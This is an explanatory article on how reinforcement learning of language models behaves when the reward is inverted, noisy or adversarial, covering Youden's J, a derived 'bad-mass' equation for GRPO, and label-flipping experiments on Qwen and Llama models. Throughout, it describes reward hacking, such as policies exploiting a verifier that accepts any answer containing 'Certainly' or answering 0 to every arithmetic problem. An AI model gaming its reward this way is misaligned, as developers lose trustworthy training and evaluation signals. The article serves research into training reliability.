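# Inverted and adversarial rewards in reinforcement learning: what a policy learns when the reward points the wrong way

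## What it means for a reward to point the wrong way

In reinforcement learning, a program produces an action or a piece of text, some procedure gives it a numerical score called the reward, and a learning algorithm adjusts the program to make high-scoring outputs more likely. Developers have long used this method for games and robots. They now also use it in the later stages of training large language models, where the reward often comes from software that checks a maths answer or runs code against tests.

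Reinforcement learning works only as well as the reward matches what the developers want. An inverted reward is the extreme mismatch, scoring bad outputs higher than good ones. A misplaced minus sign or swapped labels in a dataset can cause it. An attacker may also choose such a reward deliberately, which makes it adversarial. Milder faults are far more common. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, survey 58 studies of automatic checkers and their errors. These errors include answer checkers rejecting correct answers in unexpected formats, unit tests accepting incorrect programs, and language-model judges approving empty responses.

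How wrong does a reward have to be before training makes a program worse? A natural first guess is that reversing the reward reverses what the program learns to do. We need some definitions to state this guess precisely and see where it could fail.

### The policy, the two rewards and the update

A policy, written π, is the rule that gives each possible response y to a prompt x its probability, π(y | x). In a language model the weights, θ, fix these probabilities. The true objective is what the designer wants, and a true reward r(x, y) expresses it as a number for each response. A policy's expected return is then

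V(π, r) = Σ π(y | x) · r(x, y), summed over all responses y.

A policy's return is the sum of each response's reward multiplied by the probability that the policy gives that response. For tasks with many steps, *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) writes the return in the same way, but with the discounted frequency of each state and action in place of the probability. In both cases the return is linear in the reward, and the argument about inversion depends on little else.

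The learning algorithm receives only a training reward s(x, y), not r, and tries to raise V(π, s). In the language-model work, a verifier (a program, a test suite or another model) usually supplies s, giving 1 to responses it marks right and 0 to those it marks wrong.

The standard way to raise V(π, s) is a policy-gradient update. The algorithm samples G responses to a prompt and changes the weights by

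Δθ = η · (1/G) · Σ Aᵢ ∇ log π(yᵢ | x).

Here ∇ log π(yᵢ | x) is the direction of weight change that makes response yᵢ more probable, η is the step size, and Aᵢ is the response's advantage, which is how far its reward is above or below some baseline. The update makes a response more probable if its advantage is positive and less probable if it is negative. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom et al., 2026) starts from this form of the update in its theory of unreliable verifiers.

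Algorithms differ in the baseline. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, takes it from the other responses to the same prompt:

Aᵢ = (sᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards).

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that a response's advantage depends entirely on its value relative to the other responses to the same prompt. Adding the same constant to every reward therefore changes nothing, while multiplying every reward by −1 flips the sign of every advantage. For example, if four responses have rewards 1, 0, 0, 0, the first has an advantage of 1.73 and the others have −0.58 each. Swapping the labels changes the rewards to 0, 1, 1, 1 and the advantages to −1.73 for the first and 0.58 for each of the others. With 0/1 rewards, swapping the labels therefore has the same effect on the advantages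 as flipping the sign of the reward.

Many training runs add a KL penalty, a cost for moving the policy's probabilities away from those of a reference model π₀, usually the model at the start of training. The algorithm then maximises

The objective is V(π, s) − β · D(π ‖ π₀), where D(π ‖ π₀) = Σ π(y | x) · log [π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)] is the KL divergence of π from π₀.

D is zero when π and π₀ assign the same probabilities to responses, and it grows as π shifts probability onto responses that π₀ rarely gives. The coefficient β sets the weight of the penalty; *DeepSeekMath* used 0.04. Standard GRPO includes the penalty, but it is optional. *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026) leaves it out of the objective, and Rad and colleagues set β to zero in their experiments to observe the effect of the reward alone.

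### Five kinds of wrong reward

Exact inversion means that the training reward s equals −r, where r is the intended reward, or 1 − r if rewards are 0 and 1. This reverses the ranking of responses but keeps the differences between their rewards the same size.

Negative correlation is a looser relation. Among the responses a policy samples, those with above-average true reward tend to get below-average training reward, though there may be exceptions.

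A random reward ignores the response altogether, as a coin toss would.

Random label flips reverse the correct verdict with a probability that depends only on whether the response is correct. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this noise with systematic errors, which depend on the query and on features of the response, such as its format or the presence of a keyword. Systematic error rates, unlike random ones, can change during training because a policy can learn to produce or avoid a keyword.

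An exploitable error is a systematic error whose trigger the policy can learn to produce. Gupta and Joshi apply the term to wrongly accepted answers and add the condition that the policy produces the trigger often enough for training to reinforce it. For example, a verifier has an exploitable error if it accepts any response containing the word "Certainly". Even if it judges every other response perfectly, and so is hardly an inverted reward, the policy can get a high score more easily by including that word than by solving the problem.

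For verifiers that answer yes or no, two rates summarise the errors. The true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of correct responses that the verifier rewards, and the false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of incorrect responses that it rewards. Their difference is Youden's index,

J = TPR − FPR,

which is 1 for a perfect verifier, 0 for an uninformative one and −1 for one with its labels exactly swapped. A verifier that rewards 50% of correct answers and 60% of incorrect ones has J = 0.5 − 0.6 = −0.1. Rad and colleagues trained a model on exactly this setting, because their theory predicts rising accuracy when J is positive, no systematic change at zero and falling accuracy below it. They call these regimes learning, neutral and anti-learning. The neutral regime is a frozen one, in the sense that the average update leaves the policy's probabilities where they are.

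J relates random label flips to inversion. Gupta and Joshi write the average training reward of a response as FPR + J · r, where r is 1 for a correct response and 0 for an incorrect one, assuming that errors depend only on correctness. For the verifier above, this is 0.6 − 0.1 · r, so incorrect responses receive 0.6 on average and correct ones receive 0.5. On average, then, the verifier is an inverted reward at a tenth of the strength, with a lot of noise. For a random reward, J is zero.

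Commonly used verifiers have a J well above zero, at least on fixed test sets. Gupta and Joshi collect error rates for one set of competition problems. These rates give a J of about 0.90 for a rule-based checker (no false positives, 10.4% false negatives) and about 0.50 for a language-model verifier (33.6% false positives, 16.2% false negatives).

A verifier's accuracy is a poor substitute for J. Suppose a policy answers correctly 10% of the time, and a verifier rejects all of the correct answers and accepts 5% of the wrong ones. The verifier judges 85.5% of responses correctly, because most of the answers it rejects are wrong. But J is −0.05, and every response the verifier rewards is wrong.

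### Exact inversion reverses the ranking of every policy

Put −r in place of r in the formula for the return, and the minus sign comes out of the sum:

V(π, −r) = Σ π(y | x) · (−r(x, y)) = −V(π, r).

Replacing a reward r with −r reverses the ranking of all policies by return, so the best policy under r is the worst under −r. For 0/1 rewards, replacing r with 1 − r has the same effect, because V(π, 1 − r) = 1 − V(π, r).

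Whether a reward points the wrong way does not depend on the size of its values. *STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023), which presents a method for measuring the distance between reward functions, points out that a non-constant reward and its negative can be made arbitrarily close by scaling both toward zero, yet they still order policies in opposite ways. Conversely, a reward and a million times that reward are far apart but order policies identically. A numerical comparison of two reward functions can therefore miss a sign error.

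More than one behaviour can be the worst policy. If the true reward gives 0 to every wrong answer, a model that argues fluently for false conclusions and a model that prints nothing both receive the lowest reward. The inverted reward gives both the highest reward, so the ranking alone does not determine which one training would produce.

Exact inversion between two rewards is also about as rare as perfect agreement. On the scale in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), two rewards are at distance 1 if and only if they order policies in opposite ways, and at distance 0 if they order them alike; almost all pairs fall near 0.5. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and Krasheninnikov, 2022) defines a substitute reward as unhackable if raising its expected return can never lower the true one. Once every randomised policy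 is allowed, this holds only if the two rewards order policies identically or one of them is constant. For any other pair, including those near 0.5, some change of policy raises the measured return and lowers the true one.

### Negative correlation is weaker

Treating a strongly negative correlation as inversion with a few exceptions can be misleading, as an example with five possible responses to one prompt shows.

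| Response | True reward | Training reward | Probability under a skewed policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 4 | 0.24 |
| B | 1 | 3 | 0.24 |
| C | 2 | 2 | 0.24 |
| D | 3 | 1 | 0.24 |
| E | 4 | 5 | 0.04 |

Among the first four responses, the training reward is a perfect reversal of the true one, but both rewards rank E first. A policy that fully maximises the training reward therefore always answers E and earns the highest true reward available. Under the skewed policy, the mean true reward is 1.6 and the mean training reward is 2.6. Each has a variance of 1.44 and their covariance is −0.96, so the correlation is −0.96 / 1.44, or about −0.67. Anyone who plotted the two rewards for a few dozen responses sampled from this policy would probably conclude that somebody had flipped a sign.

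The true return partway through training is also misleading. Suppose each step multiplies every response's probability by an exponential of its training reward and then rescales the total to 1, which is the form Rad and colleagues derive for an update with a KL penalty on each step. The true return first falls from 1.6 to about 1.2, because A becomes more likely relative to the other common responses. It then rises toward 4 as E becomes dominant. Whether a developer reports anti-learning or success would therefore depend on how early they stopped the run.

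If the policy instead samples all five responses equally often, the correlation is exactly 0, even though the rewards haven't changed. The correlation depends on the policy that generates the data as well as on the two rewards, so a correlation reported without the policy is incomplete.

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, build this dependence into their definitions. They define a proxy reward as one that correlates positively with the true reward r over the states and actions that a chosen base policy visits. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy earns less true reward than that base policy. They explicitly exclude the inverted reward −r because, although optimising it also lowers the true reward, it was never a reasonable stand-in for r. Their traffic simulation is the reverse of the five-response example. Under ordinary human driving, higher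 average speed goes with shorter commutes. A policy trained to maximise average speed makes the autonomous cars block the on-ramps, so that the motorway flows freely while the cars behind them wait indefinitely. The correlation fails here on behaviour that human drivers almost never show.

Karwowski and colleagues drew pairs of true and proxy rewards at random across several kinds of small simulated environment. In 19.3% of 30,400 cases, the true return fell from an earlier peak as the pressure to maximise the proxy grew. Because the environments were simple and the rewards random, the percentage is weak evidence about any particular language model, but the result does show that a correlation measured at the start can change sign. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) makes a related point about learning speed. For some pairs of reward models, which one teaches better depends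 on the starting policy, even when all the starting policies are equally good by the true reward.

This problem does not arise when label flips are random. If a policy's accuracy is a, the covariance between the true reward and the verifier's verdict is a(1 − a)J. The factor a(1 − a) is positive for any policy that is sometimes right and sometimes wrong, so the correlation has the same sign as J whichever policy generates the data. This makes J convenient, but it depends on the errors being random.

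### The claim and its premises

The claim that reversing the reward reverses the policy is stronger than the identity V(π, −r) = −V(π, r), though it sounds like a restatement of it. The identity ranks policies, while the claim is about which policy a training run reaches. Deriving the claim from the identity takes five premises.

1. Errors do not depend on the response beyond its correctness. Exact inversion meets this condition automatically. A verifier with a negative J meets it only if its mistakes are random, and even the measured rates may not last: Gupta and Joshi cite a verifier whose false-positive rate rose from 0.32 to 0.83 as the model it was judging grew stronger.

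2. The optimiser adds no bias of its own. Flipping every advantage reverses the simple update given above exactly. Practical GRPO also clips the update, ignoring further gains once a response's probability has moved too far in the direction that its advantage favours. The limit is an upper one for positive advantages and a lower one for negative advantages, so a flipped sign does not produce a perfect mirror image. Rad and colleagues calculate that clipping leaves the main direction of learning unchanged as long as the steps are small.

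3. Nothing anchors the policy. A KL penalty keeps its sign when the reward loses its own. Take a reference model that answers correctly 90% of the time, and an inverted reward that pays 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. The policy that maximises the penalised objective is still right 77% of the time at β = 1, but only 0.04% of the time at β = 0.1.

4. The policy can sample what the reward favours. The update reinforces only responses that turn up. In the five-response example, a group of eight samples from the skewed policy misses E about 72% of the time. Rad and colleagues describe a barrier of this kind for ordinary training, where a model that never solves a problem gets nothing to learn from. It works in the other direction as well: a model that never errs on a question gives an inverted reward nothing to reinforce there.

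5. The policy learns only what is rewarded. The identity treats the probability of each response to each prompt as a separate dial. A neural network shares its weights across all of them, so an update that makes one wrong answer more likely may also alter answers to prompts that never appeared in training, or qualities of a response that the reward did not measure.

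## Why the sign of J decides the direction of learning

Suppose for now that all five premises hold. Training on one prompt can then be described by a single quantity, the total probability p that the policy gives to incorrect responses. Rad and colleagues, who presented their theory at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, call it the bad mass. They derive an equation for its rate of change, in which only the sign of J determines whether p rises or falls.

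### One good answer and one bad answer

Take a prompt with two possible responses, one good and one bad. A single adjustable number z, the log-odds of the bad answer, fixes the policy:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The policy-gradient update multiplies each sampled answer's advantage by the slope of that answer's log-probability. With z as the only weight, the slope is 1 − p for the bad answer and −p for the good one. The policy gives the bad answer with probability p and the good one with probability 1 − p, so the expected change in z is

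E[Δz] = η · [p · A_bad · (1 − p) − (1 − p) · A_good · p] = −η · p(1 − p) · (A_good − A_bad),

where A_good and A_bad are the average advantages of the two answers and η is the step size. A small change in z moves p by p(1 − p) times as much. If the steps are small enough to treat the number of updates as a continuous time t, then

dp/dt = −η · [p(1 − p)]² · (A_good − A_bad).

The verifier enters through the two advantages. It rewards the good answer with probability TPR and the bad one with probability FPR, so the average reward is

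q = (1 − p) · TPR + p · FPR = TPR − J · p.

Rewards are 0 or 1, so their standard deviation is σ(p) = √(q(1 − q)). GRPO subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation, which gives

A_good = (TPR − q) / σ(p) = J · p / σ(p),

A_bad = (FPR − q) / σ(p) = −J · (1 − p) / σ(p).

The gap between them is J/σ(p). Putting it into the expression for dp/dt produces the bad-mass equation:

dp/dt = −η · (J / σ(p)) · p²(1 − p)².

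When p is strictly between 0 and 1, every factor on the right except J is positive, so the bad mass falls when J is positive and rises when J is negative.

The push can be weak, as it is with the verifier from the previous section, which has a TPR of 0.5 and an FPR of 0.6. At p = 0.5, its mean reward is 0.55 and its standard deviation is 0.497. A single answer gets an advantage of about 0.90 if the verifier accepts it and −1.11 if the verifier rejects it, but over many samples the average advantage is only +0.10 for a bad answer and −0.10 for a good one.

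The factor p²(1 − p)² makes learning slow when p is near 0 or 1. With a perfect verifier, σ(p) = √(p(1 − p)) and the speed is η · [p(1 − p)]^(3/2), which is 0.125η at p = 0.5 but only about 0.001η at p = 0.01 or p = 0.99. The policy's success rate therefore changes fastest on prompts it gets right about half the time.

The derivation uses the policy's true mean and standard deviation, but GRPO estimates both from a small group of samples. Repeating the calculation with the group's own standard deviation, s_G, replaces 1/σ(p) with E[s_G]/σ(p)². This factor is never negative, so the sign result holds for any group size, but learning is slower than the equation predicts. With a perfect verifier and groups of eight, the policy learns at 93% of the predicted speed at p = 0.5 and about 26% at p = 0.99, where most groups contain eight wrong answers and produce no update.

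### Fixed points and the three regimes

A fixed point is a value of p at which dp/dt is zero, so the average update does not change the policy. When J is not zero, the two fixed points are p = 0, where every answer is right, and p = 1, where every answer is wrong. The sign of dp/dt between them determines which one the policy moves toward.

| | J > 0 (learning) | J = 0 (neutral, or frozen) | J < 0 (anti-learning) |
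|---|---|---|---|
| dp/dt for p between 0 and 1 | Negative | Zero | Positive |
| p = 0 (always right) | Attracts | Fixed, like every other p | Repels |
| p = 1 (always wrong) | Repels | Fixed, like every other p | Attracts |
| Accuracy in the long run | Rises to 1 | Stays put on average | Falls to 0 |

The usual stability test, based on the slope of dp/dt at each fixed point, is inconclusive here because that slope is zero at both ends. The policy still approaches the attracting end from any starting point strictly between 0 and 1, but it does so more and more slowly and never reaches it.

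Swapping the verifier's labels turns J into −J and leaves σ(p) unchanged, so it reverses the sign of dp/dt at every p without changing its size. On average, a run with swapped labels therefore retraces the original path backwards. Under exact inversion, a policy that starts with high accuracy degrades slowly at first. It needs 19.7/η updates to fall from 99% accuracy to 50%, but only another 5.3/η to fall to 10%.

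At J = 0 the verifier rewards good and bad answers equally often, so both have an average advantage of zero and every p is a fixed point. Rad and colleagues call this regime neutral. If something moves the policy from p = 0.30 to p = 0.35, the average update neither returns it to 0.30 nor moves it further away.

Individual updates still move the policy. In a group of eight, bad answers sometimes receive more than their share of the rewards by chance, and the policy shifts toward them. Rad and colleagues compare this with genetic drift, the chance variation of gene frequencies in a small population. These random steps shrink with the square root of the group size G and vanish as p approaches 0 or 1. In the two-answer model, a typical random step is 1/√G times as large as the step a perfect verifier would cause at the same p, or about 35% as large for a group of eight. Because random steps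 partly cancel, 1,000 of them add up to about 11 perfect-verifier steps, as long as p has not moved far.

Because of this drift, a slightly misleading verifier and a slightly informative one can look the same in a short run. If p = 0.5 and the verifier rewards about half of all answers, the systematic push overtakes the random one after roughly 1/(G · J²) updates on the same prompt. For groups of eight (G = 8), that is about 12 updates if J is 0.1 and 1,250 if J is 0.01.

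### "Rate, not fate"

At p = 0.5, learning with a mediocre verifier can be half as fast as with a perfect one. A perfect verifier has σ = 0.5 and J/σ = 2, so the bad mass falls at η/8 per update. A verifier with a TPR of 0.75 and an FPR of 0.25 has J = 0.5 and the same σ, so J/σ = 1 and the bad mass falls at η/16 per update.

Rad and colleagues summarise results like this as "rate, not fate". As long as J stays positive, the bad mass eventually goes to zero, and verifier errors affect only how long that takes. If J is negative, a mildly misleading verifier and an exactly inverted one both lead to zero accuracy, at different speeds.

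Their time-rescaling equation needs a correction. As printed, it makes the ratio of the noisy speed to the perfect speed proportional to 1/J, which would mean that a worse verifier teaches faster. The bad-mass equation gives

(speed with the noisy verifier) / (speed with a perfect one) = J · √(p(1 − p)) / σ(p).

So J belongs in the numerator, and 1/J describes the ratio of training times. The example beside the equation, in which training with J = 0.5 takes about twice as many steps, agrees with the corrected form.

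Even then, a factor of 1/J is only a rough guide, because the rest of the ratio changes with p. Near p = 0, a perfect verifier approves almost everything, so the standard deviation of its rewards shrinks, and GRPO magnifies the few remaining differences by dividing by it. If a verifier sometimes rejects good answers, the standard deviation stays sizeable and this magnification doesn't occur. Solving the equation for a verifier with J = 0.5 and symmetric errors shows that going from 50% to 90% accuracy takes 2.4 times as long as with a perfect verifier, and going from 50% to 99% takes 4.9 times as long.

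Late in training, if the verifier produces any false negatives, the bad mass falls as σ₀/(ηJt), where σ₀ = √(TPR · (1 − TPR)). If it produces none, the bad mass falls much faster, as 4/(η²Jt²). "Fate" here refers to the limit of endless training, so a developer with a fixed budget will still usually end up with a worse policy if the verifier is worse. Rad and colleagues say that their own runs on programming problems were too short to show where accuracy ends up.

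The speed of learning depends on the type of verifier error as well as on J. Take two verifiers with J = 0.5 on a hard prompt with p = 0.9. With one that rejects half of the right answers but never accepts a wrong one, the policy learns at 69% of the speed it would reach with a perfect verifier. The speed falls to 30% with one that accepts every right answer and half of the wrong ones, because right answers are rare on this prompt and the accepted wrong answers outnumber them. At p = 0.1, the policy learns faster with the second verifier.

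Rad and colleagues found false positives more harmful than false negatives at the same J, in a model that failed most problems at the start. The speeds at high p fit that result. They instead cite their late-stage formulas as support, but those formulas favour the verifier with no false negatives, which did worse.

The formulas for a negative J also need correcting. When FPR lies strictly between 0 and 1, accuracy falls as 1/t. Rad and colleagues add that the faster 1/t² decline cannot occur, because an FPR of 0 would rule out a negative J. But they omit the case FPR = 1, which includes exact inversion. In that case, the standard deviation vanishes as the last correct answers disappear. For an exactly inverted verifier, accuracy falls as 4/(η²t²), the same rate at which a perfect verifier removes the last errors.

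### Several good answers and several bad ones

Most prompts allow many responses. Rad and colleagues group complete responses into recurring types, such as a standard solution method or a common mistake, and treat each type as one answer with its own probability. Let gᵢ be the share of good answer i among all good answers and bⱼ the share of bad answer j among all bad ones, so that each set of shares adds up to 1. Write Σg² and Σb² for the sums of the squared shares. Each sum is 1 if a single answer holds the whole share, and 1/n if n answers split it equally. With

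κ = η · (J / σ(p)) · p(1 − p),

the average updates become

dgᵢ/dt = κ · gᵢ · (gᵢ − Σg²),

dbⱼ/dt = −κ · bⱼ · (bⱼ − Σb²),

dp/dt = −η · (J / σ(p)) · [p(1 − p)]² · (Σg² + Σb²).

The last equation is the bad-mass equation with an extra positive factor, so J still decides the direction. (With one answer of each kind the factor is 2, because each answer now has its own adjustable number where the earlier derivation had one between them. A different step size makes up for it.)

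The first two equations describe competition within each group. All good answers have the same average advantage, but the policy samples the common ones more often, so the updates raise their scores more. When J is positive, any good answer whose share exceeds Σg² gains share while the rest lose it, until the one that was most common at the start has replaced the others. The opposite happens among bad answers, where the most common mistake is penalized most, so its share shrinks and the remaining probability on bad answers spreads evenly over all the mistakes.

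A negative J makes κ negative and reverses both processes. The most common mistake now receives the most reward. If two wrong answers hold shares of 0.6 and 0.4, then Σb² = 0.52 and the larger share grows at 0.6 × (0.6 − 0.52) = 0.048 times the size of κ. Rad and colleagues prove that, barring exact ties, the wrong answers converge on whichever was most probable at the start, so anti-learning in this model produces a policy that repeats one mistake. They also prove that the good answers even out as they dwindle.

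They derive this result without testing it. Their experiments measured accuracy and did not record how varied the wrong answers were.

A test would need carefully chosen prompts, because accuracy can collapse long before the errors concentrate on one wrong answer. Suppose a question has one right answer and two wrong ones, which account for 0.6 and 0.4 of the errors, and accuracy starts at 50%. By the time accuracy has fallen to 1%, the leading wrong answer's share of the errors has risen only to about 0.83. These figures do not depend on the learning rate or on how negative J is, since the fall in accuracy and the concentration of errors speed up and slow down together. With 100 almost equally common wrong answers, the differences between their shares grow by only about 5% over the same fall. Concentration should therefore be easiest to see on questions with a few tempting wrong answers,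 and hardest on open-ended programming problems that a model can fail in hundreds of ways.

The prediction also depends on the algorithm. Rad and colleagues note that under a natural-gradient method, which rescales updates to allow for how easily each probability moves, equally rewarded good answers keep their relative shares apart from sampling noise, and so do equally rewarded bad answers. The update in the previous section's five-response example also preserves these shares, because it multiplies the probabilities of equally rewarded answers by the same number. The sign of J determines whether accuracy rises or falls under either kind of update, but only the ordinary policy gradient adds the concentration.

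### Limits of the equation

No update can give a positive share to an answer whose probability is zero. Language models rarely assign a probability of exactly zero, but with sampling, a very small probability has nearly the same effect. An answer with a probability of one in a million appears in about one of every 125,000 groups of eight samples.

Rad and colleagues set clipping to act once a response's probability has changed by 20%. Clipping adds at most a term proportional to η², so it can be left out of the equation when steps are small. With larger steps, or several updates on the same batch of responses, clipping can take effect and change the policy in a way that J does not describe. A KL penalty, by contrast, moves the resting point to somewhere between 0 and 1.

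J can change during training, so the equation gives the direction of learning only for the current error rates. If the verifier whose false-positive rate rose from 0.32 to 0.83 had kept a true-positive rate of 0.8, J would have fallen from 0.48 to −0.03, and training would have gone from improving the model to slowly damaging it. Rad and colleagues suspect a smaller effect of this kind in their anti-learning runs. As a model gets worse, its responses may grow longer and hit the length limit. The training software then gives them a reward of zero, which could lower J further.

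J can also differ between prompts, and an average over a dataset hides this. Suppose the answer key is wrong for one question. The verifier then rejects every correct answer and accepts only the wrong answer that matches the key, so J is negative for that question however well the verifier does on others. If 5% of the policy's wrong answers match the key, J starts at −0.05. As the policy learns to give the keyed answer, the false-positive rate rises toward 1 and J falls toward −1. Meanwhile, the policy may keep improving on the other questions.

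### Earlier work on flipped labels and rewards

The index J comes from medical statistics, where W. J. Youden proposed it in 1950 for rating diagnostic tests. Its use in reinforcement learning also predates language-model verifiers. Wang, Liu and Li (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning with Perturbed Rewards*, studied learners that observe a corrupted version of the true reward. They describe the corruption with a confusion matrix C, a table giving the probability that each true reward turns into each observed one. For two reward levels it contains two error rates: e₊, the chance that a high reward appears as a low one, and e₋, the chance that a low reward appears as a high one. In the language of verifiers, TPR is 1 − e₊ and FPR is e₋. The determinant of the matrix is then

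det(C) = 1 − e₊ − e₋ = J.

Wang and colleagues built on 2013 research by Natarajan and others on training classifiers with randomly flipped labels. If the error rates are known, a learner can replace each observed reward with a corrected one whose average equals the true reward. The correction divides by J = 1 − e₊ − e₋, so the variance of the corrected reward grows without limit as J approaches zero. In the frozen regime, where J is zero, the correction fails because the observed rewards contain no information about the true reward.

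The two theories give different results when J is negative. Wang and colleagues prove that their corrected learner needs at most on the order of 1/det(C)² times as many samples as one with clean rewards. Because det(C) is squared, the bound is the same for J = −0.5 as for J = 0.5. A learner that corrects for a misleading verifier can therefore use it as well as an equally informative one with positive J. Rad and colleagues analyse a learner that uses its rewards without correction, which succeeds when J is positive and collapses when J is negative.

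The two results also differ in how much noise slows learning, with one giving 1/J² samples and the other roughly 1/J steps. The bad-mass equation describes only the average update, which shrinks in proportion to J. A sample bound must also account for random variation around that average, and the earlier estimate that the systematic push overtakes drift after 1/(G · J²) updates likewise scales as 1/J².

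The sign of J decides the direction of learning only for verifiers that answer yes or no, because no single number plays the role of J when there are more than two reward levels. *The Distributional Reward Critic Framework for Reinforcement Learning Under Perturbed Rewards* (2024) extends the confusion matrix to continuous rewards by dividing their range into intervals, and points out that reward corruption of this kind can change which policy is best. The sign of the matrix's determinant does not show when this happens. Exactly reversing four reward levels swaps two pairs, so the determinant is +1, the same as for perfect rewards.

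An earlier paper, *The RL Perceptron* (Patel, Lee and colleagues, 2023), also describes policy learning with differential equations, for a very simple neural network that makes a series of choices and receives a reward at the end. It shows that adding penalties for failure can create fixed points, where the network stops improving before it reaches the best policy. A network that uses the same weights for every input can settle at such a point. The bad-mass equation treats each prompt separately and gives every answer its own adjustable number, so for a non-zero J it has no fixed points between complete success and complete failure.

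## Experiments that flip the rewards of language models

The bad-mass equation predicts that the sign of J determines whether accuracy rises or falls, and that J/σ determines how fast. Rad and colleagues tested both predictions by adding known errors to a verifier for Python programs. Accuracy moved in the predicted direction. It changed at roughly the predicted speed when J was positive, but fell far faster than predicted when J was negative.

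### One small model and six verifiers

Rad and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B, an open language model with about 3 billion parameters, on 10,239 programming problems. The model wrote eight programs each time a problem came up. Unit tests marked each program right or wrong, and each verdict was then kept or flipped at random, independently of the others. Training used GRPO with no KL penalty and lasted 1,410 steps, or two passes through the problems. They ran each setting five times and measured the share of 594 held-out problems that the model solved on its first attempt, which was about 12.8% before training.

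| J | False-positive rate | False-negative rate | Accuracy after training | Change in points | Change the equation predicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 20.8% | +8.0 | (used to set the step size) |
| 0.7 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 18.6% | +5.8 | +4.3 |
| 0.3 | 0 | 0.70 | 16.0% | +3.2 | +2.1 |
| 0.3 | 0.70 | 0 | 14.6% | +1.8 | +1.6 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 13.4% | +0.6 | 0 |
| −0.1 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.16% | −12.6 | −0.4 |

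The last column comes from solving the bad-mass equation for groups of eight samples. The calculation assumes that the model starts at 12.8% on every problem, which is certainly too simple, and fits the one unknown (step size times number of steps) to the run with a perfect verifier. For positive J, the equation ranks the noisy verifiers correctly and predicts each result to within about 1.5 points. The gain at J = 0 is fewer than four problems out of 594.

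The last row does not fit at all. At the starting accuracy, J/σ is about −0.2 for the verifier with J = −0.1 and about 1.6 for the one with J = 0.3 and only false negatives. Accuracy should therefore have fallen much more slowly with the first verifier than it rose with the second, but the fall was four times as large as the rise. It was also nearly 30 times the predicted fall, and this ratio understates the mismatch because accuracy could hardly have fallen further. Under the equation, reaching 0.16% accuracy would take about 1,700 times as many updates as the run contained. Under the natural-gradient version, which slows less near 0% and 100%, it would still take about 100 times as many.

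### Why was the fall so steep?

Random noise alone can't explain the result at J = −0.1. The verifier with J = 0 flips half of all verdicts, so its rewards are just as noisy, yet the model trained on it ended slightly better than it began. Mistakes in the underlying unit tests don't explain the result either. When two independent sets of random errors are applied in sequence, their values of J multiply, so imperfect tests would have weakened the push toward wrong answers.

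The automatic zeros for responses that hit the length limit, which Rad and colleagues suspect may have lowered J further, are also a doubtful explanation. Such a zero is a false negative only if the response would have been correct with more room. A program that breaks off in the middle is a wrong answer, so giving it a zero is correct and reduces the false-positive rate. If the limit cuts off only wrong responses, J becomes positive once it cuts off more than a sixth of them. Truncation would then have slowed the damage, at least by discouraging endless responses. The opposite would hold if the software marked a truncated response as a failure before flipping the verdict, because rambling would then earn a reward 60% of the time.

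Differences between problems change the predicted speeds, but not by enough to explain the result. A model with 12.8% accuracy probably solves a few problems often and most of them never. But whatever the starting accuracy on a problem, the equation gives a verifier with J = −0.1 at most about a tenth of a perfect verifier's speed, so no mixture of problems makes the initial fall faster than the initial rise.

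The remaining premise is that the policy learns only what is rewarded. The equation gives each problem its own adjustable numbers, but each training problem came up only twice and the held-out problems never did. Everything the table measures therefore came through weights that all problems share. This sharing probably makes failure easier to learn than success, because many habits, such as leaving out a closing bracket or trailing off into repetitive text, can each make a model fail every programming problem, while no single habit makes it solve them all.

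The verifier with J = −0.1 weakly rewards such a habit. A wrong answer has an average advantage of only about +0.03, against random variation of about 1 per response. This advantage is too small to distinguish from random variation on a single problem, which gets 16 responses in the whole run. But a run contains about 164,000 responses across all problems, and if a tenth of them show the habit, their advantages add up to roughly three times the random variation in their sum. The model could therefore learn to write broken programs on every problem, even though the reward is too weak to teach it anything about a particular one.

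This is a hypothesis, because Rad and colleagues report how often the programs passed but not how they failed. Counting the programs that do not run would test it. Their table also includes only one negative value of J. Testing others could show whether J = −0.5 destroys a model faster than J = −0.1, and how close to zero J can get before the collapse stops.

### Exact inversion on fresh arithmetic

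In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) inverted the reward completely. They worried that Qwen models had already seen popular maths benchmarks, so they wrote a program that generates new arithmetic expressions from whole numbers up to 100 and their fractions, squares and cubes. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Llama3.1-8B-Instruct with GRPO on expressions with five or ten steps, using 700 problems of each length for training and 300 for validation.

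The answers often have many decimal places, and a model would almost never earn an all-or-nothing reward. Wu and colleagues therefore gave partial credit. For a model's answer a and a correct answer b, the reward was

r = 1 − 0.5 · min(|a − b|, 1) − 0.5 · min(|a − b| / |b|, 1),

with a tiny constant added to |b| to avoid dividing by zero. The inverted reward was 1 − r. With the correct reward, performance improved steadily. With the inverted one, it collapsed rapidly, and Wu and colleagues describe similar findings for Llama. Their training objective includes a KL penalty, which evidently did not hold the policy in place.

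The formula may explain why the collapse was quick. One example problem has the answer 8,586.0004. A near miss of 8,600 earns an inverted reward of about 0.5, while an answer of 0 earns the full 1. An answer of 0 also earns almost exactly 1 on every other problem whose correct answer has an absolute value of at least 1. A policy can therefore get nearly the highest possible reward by learning to give the same response to every problem, without doing any arithmetic.

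A 2026 experiment outside maths and programming supports the same conclusion. Some training methods use a rubric, a list of criteria by which a judge model scores each response. Gupta and Joshi report that negating the criteria lowered one model's scores from 23.4 to 2.9, while leaving criteria out did only moderate damage. They compare negating criteria to a negative J and omitting them to a smaller positive J.

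### Negative J without a collapse

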